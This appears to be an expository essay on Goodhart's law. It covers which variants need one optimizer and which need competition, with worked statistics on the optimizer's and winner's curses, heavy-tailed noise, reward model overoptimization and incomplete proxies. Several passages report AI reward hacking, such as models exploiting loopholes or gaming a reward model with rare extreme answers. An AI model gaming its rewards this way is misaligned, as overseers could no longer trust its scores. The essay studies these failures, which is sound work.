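# Which forms of Goodhart's law need competition and which need only one optimizer

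## Goodhart's law, its four variants and the number of optimizers

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimize for the measure. Standardized tests are a common example. A school system that wants educated pupils rewards schools for test scores. Teachers then teach to the test, and scores go up but no longer track what the pupils have learned. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) collect similar cases from economics, academia, machine learning and ecology in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*.

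The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who became an adviser at the Bank of England in 1969. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, identifies that sentence with the law. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper alongside the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney, and lists the paper as the first to mention the idea.

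Most people know the law in a later, shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities. *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes Strathern and explains the law as the observation that measuring something changes how people behave. That explanation involves a second party, the people being measured, who notice the measure and respond to it. Goodhart's own sentence requires only a regularity and someone who puts pressure on it, so it is not obvious from the wording whether the law needs other people.

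### Goals, proxies and pressure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say the term "Goodhart's law" has been used so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and they redefine it with a small model. In the model, a *regulator* chooses a measure and acts on it. The regulator could be a government, an owner, a basketball coach, or the training process that adjusts an AI system. It has a *goal* but knows too little to act on it directly, so it acts on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. G(s) is how well a state of the world s serves the goal, and M(s) is the proxy's value in that state. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing in this way makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

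*Optimization pressure* is how strongly someone selects or changes states of the world to raise the proxy. In the model, a higher c means more pressure. A coach who uses height as a proxy for playing ability applies little pressure by rejecting players under 5 feet 8, and a great deal by accepting only players who are at least 7 feet tall. An *optimizer* is whoever or whatever applies the pressure.

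The pressure can take two forms. *Selection* means picking among existing options by their proxy value, without altering them. *Intervention* means acting on the world to change the proxy's value. A coach who signs the tallest applicants is selecting, while one who hands out thick-soled shoes is intervening, which raises measured height without making anyone play better. An engineer who chooses among ten finished programs by their test scores is also selecting. The choice cannot change how well any of the programs works on other inputs, though the winner may still disappoint because luck probably contributed to its score. If the engineer instead rewrites a program so that it passes the test, the rewriting itself can break the link between score and quality.

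Manheim and Garrabrant also count evolution as a kind of selection, because the survivors of one generation determine what the next looks like. A market that drives out unprofitable firms works similarly.

### The four variants

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety, proposed the four variants in an online post in 2017. The post included a basketball example for each variant. His 2018 paper with David Manheim gave the variants simple formal models and split some of them further.

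*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Selecting for an imperfect proxy means selecting for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimization pushes the proxy to values so unusual that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball.

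In *causal Goodhart* the regulator intervenes on the proxy, and the goal does not follow, because the proxy was never what produced the goal. Someone who wishes to be taller might notice that good basketball players tend to be tall, and take up basketball. (Height is the goal this time and skill the proxy.)

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves an agent with a different goal who exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy. For example, players who hope to turn professional might lie about their height. People most often have this variant in mind when they cite Goodhart, according to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on.

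The variants often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant add that they tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. The ordering suggests caution about any proxy that has behaved well so far, since its behavior under weak optimization may reveal nothing about its behavior under strong optimization.

Manheim and Garrabrant model the first three variants with a single actor, a regulator who selects or intervenes. Other actors appear only in the fourth, adversarial Goodhart, where they produce the earlier effects on purpose or by reacting to incentives. An agent can make the noise worse, drive the system to an extreme, or tamper with the causes of the proxy. Adversarial Goodhart therefore differs from the other three in who causes the collapse, though the statistics of the collapse can be the same.

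A year later, Manheim (2019) distinguished single-agent from multi-agent failures more sharply in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The paper classes regressional, extremal and causal failures as single-agent and describes five multi-agent failures. In accidental steering, several agents together move a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. In coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. Neither of these requires ill will. The other three involve an opponent. In adversarial misalignment, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of the world. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent fakes or hides the evidence from which the victim learns. In goal co-option, the opponent gains control of the systems the victim runs on or relies on.

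### Three arrangements and two questions

Sorting failures into "single-agent" and "multi-agent" puts cases with two agents in the same category as cases with many. If an employer pays its only employee a bonus based on the number of reports filed, the employee may file many worthless ones. The employer and employee have different goals, but nobody is competing. Because more than one agent is involved, it is easy to blame competition for the worthless reports by mistake.

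These cases can be separated into three arrangements. In the first, one optimizer acts alone, and nothing else in the world responds to the proxy. In the second, a regulator deals with one agent that has a different goal. In the third, many rivals pursue the same proxy and undergo *competitive selection*, in which actors or practices that score better survive and spread while the others shrink or disappear.

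The second and third arrangements differ in the source of the pressure. The employee files worthless reports because the employee's goal differs from the employer's, and an employee who shared the employer's goal would have no reason to. Sharing the goal is less protection among rivals, because a firm that cares about its customers can still lose its place to one that cares only about sales figures. Oliver Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) focuses on this third arrangement and claims that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. John and colleagues, including Braganza, give a broader account, in which the pressure arises whenever incentives or selection rest on an imperfect proxy, as they do even for a single employee with a bonus.

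For each variant, we can ask whether the failure requires other actors (*necessity*) and whether more actors make it worse (*amplification*). A failure that can occur with only one actor can still get worse when there are more.

Manheim's model of accidental steering shows how one strong optimizer or several weak ones can cause the same failure. Suppose a proxy tracks the goal up to a level of 100, and pushing the proxy any higher harms the goal. One optimizer strong enough to reach 150 causes the failure by itself. Ten weaker optimizers that can each add only 15 also reach 150 together, although none of them could do any harm alone.

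There is a trap in this comparison. Take away nine of the ten and nine tenths of the pressure goes with them, so of course the failure stops. That does not establish that the failure depended on there being ten parties. A fairer test holds the total pressure fixed and asks whether a single optimizer with all of it would do the same damage. If it would, the crowd contributed only force. If it would not, the crowd contributed something else, and in this example one can say what: none of the ten could see what the others were adding, whereas a single optimizer watching the total might have stopped at 100. (It might also not have stopped. One optimizer can be ignorant of where the limit lies just as ten can.)

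### Where AI training belongs

Training an AI system usually follows the second arrangement. The developer is the regulator and chooses a reward, which is the proxy. The system is the agent, and it learns whatever behavior earns the reward. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal sets incentives for an agent whose actions it can observe only imperfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares this problem to designing reward functions, and Demski and Garrabrant describe building a successor more intelligent than its maker as a special case of the problem.

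*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) formalizes the parallel. Task quality has N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K < N, and the agent has limited effort to divide among the N dimensions. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real objective, drives the agent's behavior. If the developer gives an unmeasured dimension the weight w, the agent behaves as though its weight were only (1 − λ)w, so it shifts effort toward the dimensions the evaluation covers.

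Suppose two dimensions matter equally, but only one is measured, and it is rewarded at its true weight. Let λ be ½, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The developer would want effort split evenly. But the agent's effective weights are 1 for the measured dimension and ½ for the other, and its effort is proportional to the squares of these weights. Even without a competitor, it therefore puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured dimension and 20 percent into the other.

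AI researchers call the resulting behavior *reward hacking*, in which the system scores well on the reward while neglecting or bypassing what the reward stood for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law. Reward hacking can extend to the kind of rules that govern societies. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that a language model trained for high scores in simulated regulatory systems discovered loopholes without being told to look for them and without having any rivals.

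A system in training sometimes has no goal of its own, and counting it as a second agent would then wrongly treat it as having a mind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe a cow detector that learns from pictures of cows in grassy fields, comes to rely on the grass, and fails to recognize a cow on sand. The only optimizer there is the training process, so the example belongs in the first arrangement. The case for a second agent gets stronger as systems plan and search for ways to score, but it does not depend on intent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua hold that optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough for failure, without deliberate deception, and Wang and Huang require only that the system's behavior look as if it were maximizing something.

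Someone who starts with one optimizer can also end up with two, possibly without knowing it. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that is itself an optimizer, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. That program's objective need not match the search's.

### Why the count matters for an AI-run economy

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems make most production, trading and management decisions. No such economy exists yet, but organizations are deploying AI agents rapidly, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). Researchers discuss the subject in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). All three arrangements would exist in such an economy at once. A company's forecasting system could overfit its own data with nobody else involved, an owner could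 set a profit target for an AI manager that meets it only on paper, and thousands of such companies could compete for the same customers and capital.

Suppose that economy went badly wrong, with profits and output climbing while the things people need ran short. One might call the disaster misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursued something other than what their developers or operators intended, or a structural failure, meaning that the harm came from how incentives and interactions fit together rather than from any single faulty system. The diagnosis affects which precautions people would take. If one optimizer with a bad proxy is enough to cause the failure, then restraining competition, or even merging every company into one, would not remove the danger, and effort should go into better objectives and weaker optimization. If the failure requires competitors, it could happen even if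 every developer built a system that did exactly what its owner wanted, because an owner who held back would lose business to one who did not. Preventing that would take rules that bind all the competitors.

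## Regressional: selecting for noise along with the goal

Regressional Goodhart needs very little to get going: one person, a list of options and an imperfect score. Call the proxy U, the goal V and the noise X (U and V are the M and G of Manheim and Garrabrant's model), and suppose that

U = V + X,

with the noise independent of the goal. An option with a high U probably has a high V, and it probably has a high X as well.

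The goal V and the noise X contribute to the proxy score U according to how much each varies. Suppose both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because their distributions are the same, each accounts for half the score on average, so E[V | U = u] = u/2. A candidate who scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. If the variances differ, the goal's share is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), which gets closer to 1 as the proxy gets more accurate.

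### The best of a hundred

Suppose someone scores 100 candidates and takes the top one. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The proxy is the sum of two independent parts, the goal and the noise, so its standard deviation is √2 and the top score averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. The winner's expected goal value is half of that, or 1.77. The candidate with the highest goal value would average 2.51, but the chooser can't see which one it is.

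| Candidates | Winner's expected proxy | Winner's expected goal value | Expected goal value of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the number of candidates grows, the gap between the winner's score and its worth widens from 1.09 to 2.29, but the winner also gets better. In every row, the chooser gets about 71 percent of what they would get if they knew each candidate's worth exactly, and no other way of using these scores beats taking the top one.

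Decision analysts call the gap the *optimizer's curse*, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in a 2006 paper. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples and gives a short proof. Suppose every estimate is right on average and the chooser picks the option with the highest estimate. The chosen option's estimate is then at least as high as the truly best option's, but its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's averages zero or more. The proof does not assume bell curves or competition.

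If three plans are equally good, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. With ten such plans, it is too high by 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the plans really differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* that paper (2007) gives new figures for three plans whose true values lie two standard deviations apart. The chooser finds the best plan 92 percent of the time but still overestimates it by 0.21, about four times the 0.05 originally published. So the chooser can make the right decision and still expect too much from it, as a statistician also points out in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

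Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, and the gap between proxy and goal does remain. But a chooser who knows the distributions can predict the gap, here by halving every score, which is why Demski and Garrabrant can call it the easiest form to beat ("just use Bayes!"). *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes Smith and Winkler's general remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation and rank the options by the result. The ranking usually stays the same if all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can change if some are noisier than others. With a standard normal goal, a plan that scores 3 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected value of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6.

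The correction requires a prior and an accurate estimate of the noise, and Ben-Haim questions where these would come from. In practice, people often skip it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decision-making in *Management Science*, the journal that had published "The Optimizer's Curse". They found that 53 evaluated their decision policies with a method known to inflate the benefits in this way.

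### A hundred bidders

Put 100 bidders in place of the 100 plans. In a common-value auction the object, say an oil field, is worth the same to whoever wins it, but nobody knows how much that is. Each bidder makes an estimate that is right on average, with errors of standard deviation 1, and bids that amount. The highest estimate wins, and on average it is 2.51 too high. A lone planner who compares 100 equally good plans overestimates the winner by exactly as much, because both cases pick out the highest of 100 draws of pure noise. (The candidates produced a smaller overestimate, 1.77, because they really differed and the winner had earned part of the lead.)

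Economists call this the *winner's curse*. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* cites earlier work that applied it to oil leases, stock market investments and baseball players. The table above applies unchanged if the rivals instead bring projects of differing quality and investors fund whichever scores best. Something similar happens on AI leaderboards when the top-scoring model gets the attention.

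The auction changes who bears the loss and who can correct the error. The planner bears the loss from a disappointing plan. In the auction, the winner overpays, the seller keeps the excess and the other 99 bidders lose nothing. Bidders can protect themselves by *shading* their bids, or bidding what the object would be worth given that they had won. With 99 rivals and no other information, a bidder should assume that their estimate, if it is the highest, is 2.51 too high. But unlike a planner, who knows how many plans were considered, a bidder may have to guess the number of rivals.

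There can also be fewer independent estimates than bidders. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75 percent of the time. If the errors are identical, the estimates are equal and too high only half the time, so their average error is zero. A hundred firms that all relied on the same AI forecaster would therefore suffer less from the winner's curse than a hundred with their own forecasters, although any mistake in the shared forecast would affect all of them.

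### When any one actor can go ahead

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who, unlike bidders, want only the common good. Each can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and does so if their own honest estimate of its value is positive. The step therefore happens if even one actor overestimates its value by enough. If the true value is −1 and the errors are standard normal, a single actor would go ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors and 82 percent with ten.

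One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. The grazier Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly remarking that "a few rabbits could do little harm." The population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's overestimate of the value of releasing rabbits harmed everyone, including those who had judged correctly.

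Actors can correct for this curse too, by demanding a higher estimate before they act. In a version of the model where the step's value is standard normal, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate, but two actors should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues also consider an odd rule that lets only the tallest person able to take the step decide. This removes the group's bias toward action without improving anybody's judgment, so the bias must come from the number of independent decisions. One person who reassessed the step every morning, with fresh errors each time, and acted on the first positive estimate would therefore do just as badly as a group.

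It is less clear whether the extra action is harmful overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks their contemporaries opposed. They reply that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. That seems fair, but it means we cannot tell from the number of actors alone whether they are doing too much.

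### When the noise has heavy tails

When the noise is normally distributed, harder selection still yields more of the goal. This can fail when the noise has *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Go back to the candidates and suppose that one score in a thousand contains a typing error, which adds a random amount of up to a million points regardless of merit. With 10 candidates an error is unlikely, and the winner's expected goal value is 1.08, almost the same as before. With 100 candidates it is 1.60. With 1,000 there is a 63 percent chance that at least one score contains an error, in which case the largest error almost always wins, and the expected goal value drops to 0.84. With 10,000 it is practically zero, so the chooser might as well have drawn a name from a hat. (Noise with an upper limit only imitates a heavy tail,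 but the imitation is good over this range.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a smoother version. Their goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the independent noise follows a power law, with a density that falls as x^(−β) for some β above 3. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then falls back to its level without selection. Among the top scorers, a higher proxy goes with a lower goal, which they call *strong* Goodhart. With exponential noise, the expected goal levels off without falling, which is *weak* Goodhart. If both the goal and the noise follow power laws, the proxy remains excellent when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes negatively correlated with the goal among top scorers when the noise has the heavier tail. A high overall correlation offers little protection against heavy-tailed noise.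 By their rule of thumb, selecting less than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives conditions under which selection gains nothing in the limit, so that the expected value of the goal V given a proxy score U of at least t, E[V | U ≥ t], falls back to E[V] as t rises. This happens when the noise X is independent of the goal and *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two draws have a huge sum, one of them accounts for almost all of it. The goal must also have a finite mean and a tail thinner than the noise's by more than a factor of t^p, for some p above 1. Gains are instead unlimited when the noise is independent of the goal and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t rises, as it does for normal noise, provided the goal has a finite mean and no upper bound.

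Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with a single optimizer, a language model in training. Developers often train such a model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a second network that rates its answers, and penalize it for straying too far from its original behavior. If the scoring errors have heavy tails, the language model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no penalty, without becoming more useful, by very rarely giving answers with extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring. But they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and suspect that this dependence is why optimizing such scores can still make answers worse.

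If the goal and the noise are dependent, their tails alone no longer determine whether the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the noise, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the proxy weakens, which they call *benign*. Their conclusion that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light is too general. Kwa and colleagues describe a measurement that is exact for very good and very bad options but has normal noise, with variance 4, for middling ones. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling option with a large positive error, so the expected goal stops growing.

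When the noise depends on the goal, selection can lower the goal as well as cancel the gains. In a heavy-tailed example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low goal values, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal has no minimum and the worst options have the heaviest-tailed noise. Selection then lowers the expected goal without limit, even though the noise averages zero and has the same variance for every option.

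### What rivals add

Regressional Goodhart needs only one optimizer, in both its mild and its severe forms. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang with one recommendation algorithm and one user, the setting that scored highest on the measure, out of 100,000, achieved a goal value of 986, when 56,539 was possible. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with the goal but underestimated how addicted the user would become.

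Adding one agent with a different goal does not by itself change the result. If an employee scores 100 plans and hands over the top one, the employer gets a plan worth 1.77 on average, the same as if the employer had scored them. If the employee's goal affects which plans get scored or how large the errors are, the failure becomes adversarial.

Having many competitors amplifies the effect, mostly by adding draws. A hundred firms that each test ten plans and bring their best to market produce the same winner, on average, as one firm that tests a thousand. Whether more draws improve the winner depends on the noise. If the noise is normal, going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the overestimate by 29 percent, but the winner is still better. With the typing errors, the same increase cuts the winner's value almost in half.

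## Extremal: pushing a proxy past its tested range

The scores in the last section were reasonable measures that contained errors. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works across the range where people have tested it, but optimization leads to cases outside that range.

A proxy's error does little harm if it is small for every available option. If the error never exceeds ε, the option with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best option. The gap reaches 2ε only if the proxy value is ε too low for the best option and ε too high for the chosen one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this bound and adds that a small error on tested examples does not guarantee it, because the error may be much larger for the options that optimization reaches.

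### Two ways for the relationship to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish *model insufficiency* from *change in regime*. In model insufficiency, one relationship between proxy and goal holds throughout, but whoever built the proxy captured only part of it. Their formula is

M = G(s) + G′(s),

where G′ is the error, small in familiar states and large in others. Suppose x bags of fertilizer raise a field's yield by 10x − x². A farmer who has never used more than half a bag sees what looks like a straight line, and plans with M = 10x. At half a bag the farmer expects 5 and gets 4.75. At five bags the farmer expects 50 and gets 25, which is the most the field can give. At ten bags the farmer expects 100 and gets nothing. Machine-learning engineers make the same mistake when they fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms hardly matter in their data.

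In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs on the two sides of a boundary a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer match wind damage as they did at lower speeds. If a = 100, x = 0 and y = −50 in the formula, the goal drops from 100 to about 50 as the proxy crosses the boundary, and the proxy must reach 150 before the goal is back at 100.

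The farmer could have found the bend within the tested range by measuring more precisely, because the same curve applies inside and outside it. When the regime changes at a boundary, no amount of data from below the boundary can reveal y, so the optimizer needs either a theory of what lies beyond it or someone who has already been there.

### One language model and its scorer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy fails when language models of the GPT-3 generation are optimized against it. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labeled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, was the goal, and a small model's score was the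 proxy.

They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Gao and colleagues tracked how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

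- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they wear off. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the optimized model is worse than the one it started from. These are round numbers for illustration. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, while the experiment's largest n, 60,000, gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

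"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since ordinary noise alone would not have made the gold score fall. It suggests answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length, and continues to do so past the point where extra length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the language model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. In this experiment, then, the point where the gold score began to fall depended much more on the proxy than on the size of the language model.

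Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is now the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of the true reward, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling, whatever the method.

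They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that each proxy could achieve grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, that form explained 99.2 percent of the variation, against 57.1 percent for growth in proportion to M. Growth in line with log M fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40 percent, so it only modestly extends the range in which the proxy is safe to optimize.

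The theory also helps explain why real scores fall instead of leveling off. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proofs gives every response its expected true reward, given the data. A response that has never been compared with another gets an average score, so optimizing too hard wastes effort but does no damage. A trained reward model can instead give an unfamiliar response a very high score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that best-of-n stops improving beyond roughly 64 to 256 samples. It cites no evidence for those figures, and no fixed number can be right if the limit depends on the data.

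A single small error in a proxy can lead an optimizer badly astray. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a reward of, say, 100 for reaching the goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives 5 for each step spent at a stepping stone on the way. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward stays at the stepping stone permanently, because 5 at every step gives a higher average than 100 once in a long while.

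### Proxies that leave something out

A designer may know that a proxy is incomplete and use it anyway, because nobody can measure what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimizing such a proxy must end badly. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs. A robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

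The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Four attributes matter equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, and that nothing can fall below zero. Utility, the sum of the four, starts at 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and diversity and well-being reach zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

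Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles anywhere, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from it and spend the proceeds on something the proxy counts. That need not be a disaster, so they also look for conditions under which utility falls below any level one cares to name. They find two:

- For any level of utility, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction becomes either unaffordable or worse than that level.
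- Some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough before it hits its minimum.

Compactness typically holds when returns diminish, meaning each further unit of revenue adds less to utility relative to what it takes away from other attributes.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth argued that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition for a proxy to do harm. Suppose utility is x + y, where x and y are attributes that can't go below zero and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so utility is about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one of them is harmful. Compactness also fails whenever utility has a lower limit, though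 a proxy can surely still do harm then.

Neth's replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every feasible state that minimizes that attribute is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The condition classifies both starting points correctly and requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. It is sufficient but not necessary. In the recommender example, Actual Balance fails because giving up diversity alone could have raised utility to 17.3, but the system still ended below its starting point because it gave up well-being too. Neither Neth's results nor those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how soon the decline begins.

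A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it weights them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a restaurant run by an AI system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it puts too much weight on meals, it may give up satisfaction entirely. They also describe a railway junction with four switch settings, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. A proxy that assigns the correct values to the first three but 1 to the crash is right about 75 percent of the settings, yet a strong optimizer chooses the crash. In a continuous version of the model, such proxies exist at every level of accuracy below 100 percent. Cross and colleagues stress that this result is only about existence, so it does not establish that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

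*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes closer to addressing likelihood. Its main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the goal that a proxy must contain to be safe when used by a highly capable optimizer. This minimum becomes impractically large when any particular outcome is rarely achievable. But the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows such inferences within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real reward models generalize more flexibly, so the minimum may be too high for them.

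### Ten firms and an eleventh

All these optimizers were strong enough to leave the tested range alone. In accidental steering, each actor is too weak to do so, and their sum does it. Manheim gives a threshold model in which each firm i controls its own output, xᵢ, which is also its proxy. All the firms share one goal:

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T.

Let a = 5 and T = 10, and let each firm produce one unit. G is 5 + 10 = 15 with ten firms and 5 − 11 = −6 with eleven. The eleventh firm does what the other ten did, but lowers G by 21. It had good evidence for producing its unit, since each of the ten earlier units had raised G by one.

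Manheim classes this as a multi-agent failure because no agent can trigger it alone. If one owner had all eleven factories and knew the threshold, they would run ten and get 15. An owner who didn't know the threshold would start the eleventh for the same reason the eleventh firm did, and get −6. The mechanism is an ordinary regime change, and Manheim writes that accidental steering differs from the single-agent case only in that agents do not anticipate each other's actions.

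*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy breaks down. This is slightly too strong, because Gao and colleagues did predict part of their curve. But they needed the gold score to do so, and an owner who had an equivalent score would hardly need a proxy.

Having many firms does add a coordination problem when they all know the threshold. Suppose the eleven firms know that T is 10 and that there are eleven of them, and want only the common good, but cannot communicate. One firm should stay idle, but they can't agree on which. If each produces with probability q, the expected result is 5 + 11q − 22q¹¹. The best they can do is q ≈ 0.73, which gives 12.3 on average, with a 3 percent chance that all eleven produce and the result is −6.

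| | Threshold unknown | Threshold known |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of eleven factories | −6 | 15 |
| Eleven firms that cannot communicate | −6 | 12.3 on average |

The loss of 2.7 in the right-hand column arises entirely because nobody controls the sum. The firms know the threshold and are not selfish. In practice, they may not know how many other firms there are or what those firms produce, and then they will do worse.

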